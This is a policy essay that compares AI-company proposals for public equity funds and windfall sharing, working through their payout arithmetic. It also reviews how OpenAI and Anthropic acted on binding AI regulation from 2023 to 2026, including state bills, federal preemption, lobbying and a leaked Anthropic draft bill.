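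Insurance can work well for ordinary accidents, because an insurer that expects to pay for a company's mistakes will charge a careless company more and has a reason to inspect its practices. But companies buy insurance against harm to others mainly because courts can make them pay for that harm, and this liability is itself a binding rule. Contracts protect customers, but someone who falls ill from an engineered virus has no contract with the developer whose model helped to make it. The damage could also exceed everything the developer and its insurer own, in which case neither would have a sufficient reason to prevent it.

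Somin would accept more regulation than the institute. He opposes public ownership but sees legitimate arguments for restricting dangerous uses of AI, particularly in war and government surveillance. He would leave complaints about stolen creative work to the courts, which could award damages to writers, rather than let the government keep the money. The American Action Forum argues mainly against government ownership of shares and relies on competition to sort good AI products from bad ones.

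### Common ground with the companies' critics

Both camps distrust policies that companies write for themselves and deals they negotiate privately with the White House. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suspected in their 2025 article that many corporate "responsible AI" initiatives were branding meant to prevent stronger policies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks large developers profit from a sense of crisis. Both views support the suspicion behind the replacement charge, that the plans serve the companies that wrote them.

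Unlike many of the critics, Sanders does not treat sharing money and constraining companies as competing goals, and his bill uses the same shares for both. He has also sought direct restrictions, including, in March, a moratorium on new data centers and, later, a separate bill to ban superintelligence. But if Congress passed only S. 4825, legislators could put off a testing law by saying that the commission was handling safety.

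The free-market groups differ more sharply, because they see new rules on developers as part of the entanglement they oppose. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's alternative would leave developers with fewer duties than OpenAI's proposals would. Someone who argues that company-proposed social contracts replace regulation can use the institute's explanation of why large companies like industrial policy, but not its proposed remedy.

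## What a fund would pay, and who would be bound to pay it

A public stake in AI companies would pay each American about $5 a year under one plan and more than $1,000 under another. Most of the difference comes from how much of the companies the public would own. Any payment also depends on share prices and on whether anyone is legally required to hand over the shares.

### The arithmetic

For a fund that owns shares and spends part of their value each year, the calculation is:

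yearly payment per person = (stake × company value × payout rate) ÷ population

The stake is the fraction of the company that the fund owns. The payout rate is the fraction of its assets that the fund spends in a year. Endowments meant to last commonly use 4%.

In July, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so the 5% stake it had offered the government was worth about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. With an annual payout of 4%, each person would get about $5 a year. Silicon Canals divided the same stake among households and got a one-time paper value of $320 each.

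A fund that paid everyone $1,000 a year at the same rate would need $8.5 trillion. If it owned 5% of each company, those companies would have to be worth a combined $170 trillion. In 2021, Altman put the value of all US companies at about $50 trillion.

Matching gifts from other leading AI companies would help, but not nearly enough. The table uses November 2026 share prices for the listed companies and OpenAI's July valuation.

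| Public stake | Value | Per person, once | Per person, each year at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $87.5 billion | $257 | $10 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Microsoft | $418 billion | $1,228 | $49 |
| Sanders' fund | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 |
| Fund needed for $1,000 a year | $8.5 trillion | $25,000 | $1,000 |

At the 5% payout that Sanders' bill allows, his fund's yearly payment rises to $1,029, in line with his office's estimate.

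A fund could also raise more by taking a small stake in many companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz calculate that 2% of the stock of every company listed on US exchanges would be worth $1 trillion, more than 20 times the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI.

If the money went only to the country's 6.9 million unemployed people, a 4% payout from OpenAI's stake would give each of them about $250 a year, while Sanders' fund could pay each about $50,000. If unemployment stayed low, Sanders' fund could replace many lost wages, but OpenAI's stake would be too small. Neither could do so if tens of millions of people needed the money.

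### Altman's 2021 plan

The American Equity Fund that Altman proposed in 2021 would have paid far more, because large companies would have given it 2.5% of their value in new shares every year, not just once. Owners of private land would have paid the same rate in dollars.

Altman estimated that a 2.5% tax on companies and land would fund a yearly payment of about $13,500 per adult. He started from $50 trillion in companies and $30 trillion in land, assumed that both would double in ten years, and took off 15% because investors would pay less for taxed assets. That leaves $136 trillion, on which the tax would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

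More than a third of that payment would come from land, which the plan OpenAI published in April 2026 does not include. Altman's estimate is also somewhat high, even on his own assumptions, because he applied the rate to all US companies although his tax would exempt the smaller ones.

Two years of this tax would transfer about 5% of a company to the public, as much as OpenAI's whole offer. Ten years would transfer about 22%. But Altman planned to phase the tax in, with the full rate applying only once the economy had grown by 50%.

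He preferred taking shares to taxing profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. He suggested covering any company that earned enough of its revenue in America, so that companies couldn't escape the tax by moving abroad. He worried more that companies would hand cash to their shareholders instead of investing it, which would lower their value and therefore their tax. He wanted a constitutional amendment to set the permitted range of tax rates so that voters couldn't keep increasing their own payments.

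### Growth, losses and dilution

Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market show how fast the value of a stake can change. The company sold shares at $83 on 19 November, and they closed that day at $97.17, valuing it at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price fell to $73.85 the following week, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December it had reached $118.86. A 5% stake would have risen in those few days from about $66 billion to $107 billion, or from $196 to $315 per American.

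Even "5%" needs a definition, because reported valuations of Anthropic imply different share counts. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a Chinese market report, valued the company at $1.57 trillion on 3 December, less than ABC News did when the share price was lower. ABC's total implies about 18 billion shares, and the Chinese report's implies about 13 billion. One of these counts may include shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. At the December price, the choice of count changes the value of a 5% stake by more than $28 billion.

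A stake also shrinks when a company issues new shares. Anthropic issued about 956 million of the 980 million shares in its offering, and existing owners sold the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026). If the public had owned 5% beforehand, it would have owned about 4.7% afterward. Its stake would not necessarily have lost value, because the company received some $79 billion for the new shares. But the public would have had a smaller share of the votes, and it would lose money whenever a company sold new shares for less than they were worth.

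More dilution is likely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. It will have to earn the difference, borrow it or sell more shares. The matching shares in Sanders' bill would protect the public from dilution, but a one-time donation would not unless the contract added that protection.

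Sanders' $7 trillion estimate uses share prices from before the bill. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a blog post against the idea, that the bill would lower those prices, because investors would pay less for a company after the government had taken half of it with the stated aim of being able to slow it down. If prices fell by the 15% that Altman assumed for his much smaller tax, the first payment would be $875 instead of $1,029.

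Later payments would depend on the fund's returns. If the shares returned 10% a year and the fund paid out 5%, the payment would rise to about $1,680 after ten years. With no return, it would fall to about $620. The fund would have to earn 5% plus inflation to preserve what the payment can buy.

### Turning shares into cash

Shareholders can get cash by collecting dividends or by selling shares. Young technology companies usually pay no dividends because they reinvest what they earn. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it would not pay any soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). Until that changes, a fund holding only Anthropic shares would have to sell some to make any payments.

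Cameron thinks Sanders's proposal contains a contradiction, because the government would lose votes whenever it sold shares to raise money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a 50% stake is so large that the fund could sell shares regularly without weakening its influence.

Cameron has the better argument here, at least about the power to block decisions. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. The decline would be slower if the fund received shares whenever companies issued new stock. It would probably remain the largest shareholder, but after the first sale it would need other shareholders' support to win a vote.

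The sales would also tend to push prices down, because they would be very large and announced in advance. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion of stock a year, more than four times what Anthropic raised in its offering, the largest in history. The government could instead borrow against the shares, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest, but taxpayers would still owe the debt if the shares fell.

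### Alaska and Norway

Supporters of an AI fund often cite Alaska's Permanent Fund. The state constitution requires Alaska to deposit at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the fund, and the state cannot spend that principal. The fund invests the money in a wide range of assets, and each year legislators can draw about 5% of its average value over five earlier years. The averaging keeps one bad year in the markets from suddenly cutting the amount they can draw.

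Alaska's Permanent Fund stood at $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, after a return of 12.42%, and sent $3.8 billion to the state, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Most of the transfer paid for public services. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reported that legislators set the 2026 dividend at $1,000 each for nearly 600,000 people and added $200 for energy costs.

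Alaska's fund holds about $153,000 for each person who gets a dividend, and pays that person $1,000. If Sanders' fund divided its money between services and dividends as Alaska does, each American would receive about $134 a year, and the rest would go to services such as schools and health care. That may be a good use of the money, but supporters who promise $1,000 in cash are assuming that Congress won't divert it.

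Alaska law contains a formula for the Permanent Fund's dividend, but since 2016 the state has paid less than the formula would give, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that legislators decide the amount each year. The fund earned $8.2 billion in its last financial year, but for the second year in a row legislators moved none of the earnings into the protected principal to offset inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026).

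Norway's fund pays no dividend to individuals. It was worth more than $2 trillion at the end of 2025, and the government may spend about 3% of it a year, which is the expected return after inflation. That money, roughly $11,000 per Norwegian, goes into the national budget. Fortune (2026) noted that Texas and New Mexico have used their funds mainly for education.

Alaska's and Norway's funds started with oil revenue, which oil companies pay in cash, so a fund can buy a mixture of assets from the start. Norway's fund invests only abroad, and a fall in the oil price does little direct damage to its existing investments. A fund that receives donated OpenAI shares starts with a large holding in one company and has to find buyers for some of it before it can invest in anything else. OpenAI's April paper proposed a diversified fund, so the company's 5% stake would fit that plan only if the government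 sold much of it.

Oil revenue also continues for as long as companies pump oil. Alaska's first deposit, in 1977, was only $734,000. If the state had deposited nothing more and earned 10% a year, the fund would now hold about $78 million, less than a thousandth of what it actually holds. The fund became large because the law required new deposits every year.

Governments can demand those payments because they control the oil, and companies have no other way to get it. No government has the same control over AI. Even if AI is built from a public resource, as Sanders argues, developers already have the material they trained on, and they can build data centers in other countries. A tax on sales to American customers would be harder to avoid, since a company would have to give up those customers to escape it.

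### Who would have to pay

No AI company currently has a legal duty to contribute to a public fund. OpenAI's 5% was only an offer in private talks, and Cameron cites a newspaper report that Altman has since privately rejected the plan. Anthropic has pledged no shares.

The government would own any shares OpenAI transferred, so OpenAI could not simply take them back. But the transfer would not oblige OpenAI to give more later, or oblige its competitors to give any. The public's voting power would also depend on which shares it got. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes ordinary shares with one vote each and otherwise identical shares with none. One special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. A public stake of 5% in ordinary shares would therefore carry only about 2.5% of the votes, and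 the same stake in non-voting shares would carry none, though both would be worth the same per person.

A company could bind itself by contract without waiting for Congress to act. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to donate a large part of any extreme profits for the benefit of humanity. O'Keefe later reviewed a draft of Altman's 2021 essay.

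The clause would measure a company's profits against world economic output, and the company would owe nothing on ordinary profits. If it had to give away 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion today, it would pay nothing on a profit of $100 billion and $160 billion on a profit of $2 trillion. No company has ever earned close to $1.2 trillion in a year. A company might agree to sign early because the promise costs it little while such profits are unlikely, and its owners would still be extraordinarily rich if it made them.

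The beneficiaries would also differ. OpenAI's fund would be for American citizens, while $160 billion shared among all 8.2 billion people would give each person about $20. The money would do more if it went to the poorest countries or to people AI had harmed.

A windfall clause pays in cash, so nobody has to sell shares, but it pays very late. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, but Mowshowitz put its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at only $3.9 billion. A company that keeps spending its revenue on computing could become the most valuable in the world without owing anything under the clause. It could also hide profits by the methods Altman described, or move them to a related company that never signed. O'Keefe and his coauthors recognized the danger of moving profits this way, and a careful contract would cover subsidiaries and successors.

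Enforcement is the harder problem. American courts don't usually enforce a promise to make a gift unless the giver got something in return. Humanity cannot sue, so the contract would need to name a foundation or another body with the right to sue and enough money for years of litigation. Shareholders might object to the directors giving away profits, though O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American law gives directors considerable freedom to make donations. And the company would owe the money only after becoming richer than any company in history, when it could best afford to fight the case or pay for a favorable settlement.

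No leading AI developer has announced that it has signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest with its own profit cap. From 2019, its first outside investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and the right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

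That stake was more than five times the size of the one OpenAI later offered the government, so the nonprofit may have done well from the exchange. But the cap was removed before any investor had reached it. If a company and its investors can renegotiate a commitment when it looks expensive, the public can't rely on it in the extreme outcomes it was meant to cover.

A tax would bind every company that meets its criteria, including those that would never volunteer to pay. Congress could repeal it, and courts may strike down a tax that companies must pay in shares. But a company could not release itself from the tax, and changing it would require a public vote in Congress.

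### Whether a small early stake is worth having

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* argues that small stakes could matter because AI companies may soon be worth trillions of dollars. It gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. That is only $176 per American, or about three days of federal spending.

Early stakes can grow. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June. If it had given the public 5% then, the stake would have risen from about $48 billion to $83 billion by the end of its first day on the market, even after that day's share sale diluted it. A government that waits until everyone agrees that AI is valuable will have to pay more for the shares, and their owners will be less willing to give them up.

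If AI takes over much of the work people do now, as the companies warn it could, the stake would also tend to gain value just as wages fall. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that this is perverse, because people who lose their jobs would depend on the success of the companies that replaced them. Insurance works the same way, in that it pays when the loss occurs. But the payments would be small. If OpenAI's value grew tenfold to $8.5 trillion, a 5% stake would pay each person about $50 a year. For that stake alone to pay everyone $1,000 a year, OpenAI's value would have to grow 200-fold.

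Altman wrote in 2021 that starting with small payments would help people get comfortable with the idea. A government that had already set up the fund and the accounts could also send larger payments quickly if AI transformed the economy.

This works only if the public's share of the companies can grow with their value. Under Altman's earlier plan, the tax rate would rise automatically as the economy grew. A 5% donation has no such provision, so any increase would need a new law or the consent of companies that would by then have much more to lose.

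## What the companies did when binding rules were proposed

A company risks almost nothing by endorsing regulation in general, but supporting a bill creates a risk to its business because the bill sets deadlines and fines and gives someone the power to enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to respond to several such measures since 2023.

### Licensing in 2023, and the European AI Act

On 16 May 2023, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could withdraw a license from a developer that broke its safety standards. Six days later, he and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that they expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would audit the largest AI projects and could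 restrict how widely a company deployed its systems. They also suggested that governments and companies might agree to limit how much AI's capabilities grow each year. Less capable models would need no licenses or audits.

Congress had no licensing bill close to a vote, so these statements committed OpenAI to very little. In Europe, legislators were already negotiating a binding law. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to make the law less strict, arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Altman had said in May that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the law, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

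The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic said that month that they would sign it, while Meta refused. The Act applies to all three whether or not they sign, but Meta's refusal shows that companies could decline the code.

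By May 2025, Altman had changed his mind about licensing. Senator Ted Cruz asked him that month what would happen if the United States required government approval before an AI release, as Cruz said Europe did. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous".

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would not have needed a license from the state, so the bill was less strict on OpenAI than the licensing Altman had proposed to the Senate.

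OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In August 2024 the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He also argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. That is consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency, but Congress was not close to creating one. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, and "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

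In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, objecting to a new state regulator and to letting the state punish developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators dropped the regulator and largely limited penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it covered only the most expensive models.

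Amodei described his part in more detail in a December 2026 post, which the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 covered in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He therefore drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of the letter asking for amendments, and called the governor. Anthropic thus weakened the bill's enforcement and then helped the bill more than any other large developer did. A belief that the original bill had no chance could explain both actions, but the amendments also reduced Anthropic's own legal risk.

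Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. It requires no audits, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August, Lehane had written to Newsom that California should treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had already promised to sign the European code, so SB 53 would then have added almost nothing to its duties. Kwon later said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only asked the state to harmonize it with other standards.

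### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former technology worker, co-wrote it. The original version would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a repeat. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had taken no position on the bill but worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies.

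Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Both companies welcomed the result and asked for a federal law. Anthropic later listed RAISE among the laws it had helped pass.

The companies disagreed most openly in Illinois. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the two companies were backing opposing bills on who should be liable for an AI catastrophe. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded a developer from liability for mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. For example, if a model helped someone poison a city's water, the victims could not have recovered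 damages from a developer that had published its reports and been careless but not reckless.

OpenAI supported this bill in April 2026, the same month it published its paper of 20 ideas. The bill's liability shield would have removed one of the few legal reasons developers have to prevent such harm. Critics have no better evidence that the paper served as cover.

SB 315, which Illinois adopted in July 2026, requires large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, that the House passed it unanimously, and that only five senators voted against it. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Anthropic said it was the first AI laboratory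 to support the bill.

OpenAI still preferred a federal law, but Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the company was open to states acting together. SB 315 came three months after OpenAI's economic plan, and the company readily supported compulsory audits.

Amodei's December post said that after SB 53, Anthropic had promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The Massachusetts proposal would make developers hire independent evaluators to check for catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic broke with other technology companies over the proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

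### Overriding the states

State legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in the early months of 2026, and developers would rather follow a single federal standard. OpenAI had already asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws as part of a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. States would have lost the power to impose binding rules. This was plainly a proposal to replace regulation, though with voluntary cooperation rather than money.

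House Republicans soon went further and put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation into a tax bill. Supporters argued that conflicting state rules would hold back innovation, while opponents thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Obsolete, *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*).

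Amodei had opposed the moratorium in a newspaper article, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" (quoted in Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*). He wanted Congress to set a national transparency standard instead, and pointed out that no federal law required companies to disclose their safety practices (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*).

Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defense bill. Courier Newsroom found that even some members of Congress who were open to federal AI rules thought it didn't belong there. After the attempt failed, Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court.

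In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that combined safety rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best federal safety framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption of state laws (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which requires licensed outside evaluators to assess developers.

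OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That month it also asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reports and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). In June, OpenAI had wanted a federal testing center without the power to block a release. The "gates" might add that power, or they might only require a company to finish an evaluation before releasing a model, whatever the result.

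The Senate was working on its own bill. OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had been close to a deal until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. Anthropic might have found their bill too weak or too strict, so the delay alone is not much evidence of its intentions.

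OpenAI's support for FRONTIER was a real change from 2025, when it had offered only voluntary cooperation in exchange for preemption. The change also suited the company, because FRONTIER would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, replacing three sets of state duties with one set of federal duties.

### Leading the Future and the campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation of AI and a federal law that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investor Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Brockman co-wrote the 2023 proposal for an international inspection agency.

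The group made Bores its main target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Newsday reported that the group was angry about his AI legislation, and that Bores warned the attacks would deter other lawmakers from proposing similar bills.

Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against Bores, while committees with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 35.0% to 39.1%. A committee backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had spent $10 million on Lasher. If that money counts as spending against Bores, the two sides spent almost the same amount.

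The result therefore doesn't show that a supporter of regulation lost because of the industry's spending. Lasher had co-sponsored AI legislation too, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) suggested that future candidates would not avoid the subject. Kovacevich, an observer of the industry's campaigns, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure. Even if the money changed few votes, a state legislator who reads about $8 million in attack ads may decide that an AI bill is not worth the trouble.

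OpenAI does not fund Leading the Future and says no outside group speaks for it. Brockman has a right to his own politics, but he helps run the company, and his money paid for attacks on an author of a law that OpenAI had welcomed. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, saw a similar conflict between the committee's push for preemption and OpenAI's strategy of "reverse federalism", which seeks a national standard through one state law after another. Both routes could lead to a single national rule, but only reverse federalism requires states to pass laws.

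Anthropic's spending is easier to attribute because the company itself gave $20 million in February to Public First, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Leading the Future was then planning to spend $125 million during the year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)). Few companies pay to elect people who promise to regulate them. Anthropic might gain if strict rules hurt its rivals more than itself, but it is also helping to elect people who could pass laws it won't like.

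### The subpoenas to Encode

Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, accused OpenAI of intimidation. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August 2025 with a subpoena from OpenAI, while he was working to pass SB 53. In the subpoena, OpenAI requested his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin said OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to frighten critics. Other nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI also received subpoenas.

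Kwon answered that Encode had joined the case by filing a brief supporting Musk, who was trying to stop OpenAI from restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk, and Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode said Musk had not funded it.

OpenAI's answer explains why it would ask about Musk, but it explains less well why it requested messages about SB 53, which was not at issue in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who later helped Altman present the April paper, wrote at the time that "this doesn't seem great". The request would burden a small nonprofit whatever OpenAI intended, but nobody has published an internal message showing that OpenAI meant to weaken support for the bill.

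### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft broadly followed the company's June testing proposal, but its enforcement provisions were so narrow that safety campaigners, usually Anthropic's allies, attacked it.

Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers and their models. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

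The department could not then block the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

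Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, showed how hard it would be to win a case to block a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noted that the draft did not require the same attention to the harm from leaving the model on sale.

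Suppose an evaluator found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody was known to be trying. The department would have to convince a judge that the risk was imminent. By the time it had evidence of a plot, the model might have been available for months.

The October draft also let evaluators certify themselves. It set no standards for them and didn't let the Commerce Department set any, or decide what makes a model safe. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. To prevent this, Anthropic had suggested in June that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators.

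Like FRONTIER, the draft would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 but left child safety laws alone. It went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that it might be harder to stop a dangerous release under Anthropic's bill than under existing law, but he considered its provisions on security, models that escape control and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

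Anthropic had reason to fear an agency with broad powers. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and federal directives had taken its Fable model offline. A court hearing would protect a company from an official with a grudge. But that fear doesn't explain the missing standards for evaluators, since the government could license any competent evaluator, regardless of what it thought of the evaluator's clients.

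Anthropic's explanations also changed. In October a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented Anthropic's June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

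Amodei gave yet another account in December. According to 华尔街见闻, he said that his staff had turned the framework into legal language only because some congressional offices had asked for it, that the text was not even a first draft of a bill, and that he had not read it. He took responsibility for letting it look like a complete bill and for making the preemption too broad. He wrote that if Anthropic had been seriously trying to pass it, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

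A chief executive could plausibly leave a working draft unread. But Anthropic's staff had shown the draft to the people who write laws, and its spokesperson had recommended that Congress act on it. A congressional aide could reasonably have assumed that the draft was what Anthropic wanted.

### New positions in November and December

Both companies asked for stricter rules after the leak. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed in November that a federal law cover five things:

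- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- "speed limits" to keep AI systems from improving themselves without human control
- a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole

Anthropic had begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. The last two would restrain developers far more than the October draft, which was mainly about blocking individual models.

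OpenAI also used the phrase "social contract". *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the company planned to propose mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful systems and to lobby Congress harder for them after the November elections. The same campaign would include help for workers and agreements with towns near data centers. Lehane said that candidates should ask why people are "profoundly unhappy with where their social contract is". OpenAI was therefore presenting shared gains and binding limits as one program, much as Anthropic had in June.

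Amodei wrote his December post after Bullock complained that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but should now be judged by their actions. Amodei promised to campaign personally for strong rules in the states and in Congress over the coming months. The post drew about 1.9 million views. Many people replied with the opposite complaint, asking why the head of a private company was designing American law and accusing him of wanting strict rules to suppress open-source competitors.

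### Which version of the charge fits

The fines in the main laws and bills give one measure of how much regulation each company was willing to accept.

| Measure | Maximum fine | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, 30% for a repeat | Opposed | Asked for amendments, then cautiously favorable |
| EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Lobbied for lighter rules, later signed the code | Signed the code |
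| SB 53, signed in 2025 | $1 million | Asked the state to accept other frameworks instead | Endorsed |
| RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | $1 million, $3 million for a repeat | Welcomed the final version | Worried about an early version, welcomed the final one |
| SB 315, signed in 2026 | $1 million, $3 million for a repeat | Supported | Supported |

The American laws that both companies welcomed have small fines. SB 53 applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The European fines are much larger, but European legislators didn't need the companies' consent. The charge of political cover predicts that support for a bill fades as its penalties grow, and support for SB 315 can't refute this because its penalties are small. However, SB 315 added compulsory audits, which OpenAI had opposed in SB 1047 two years earlier.

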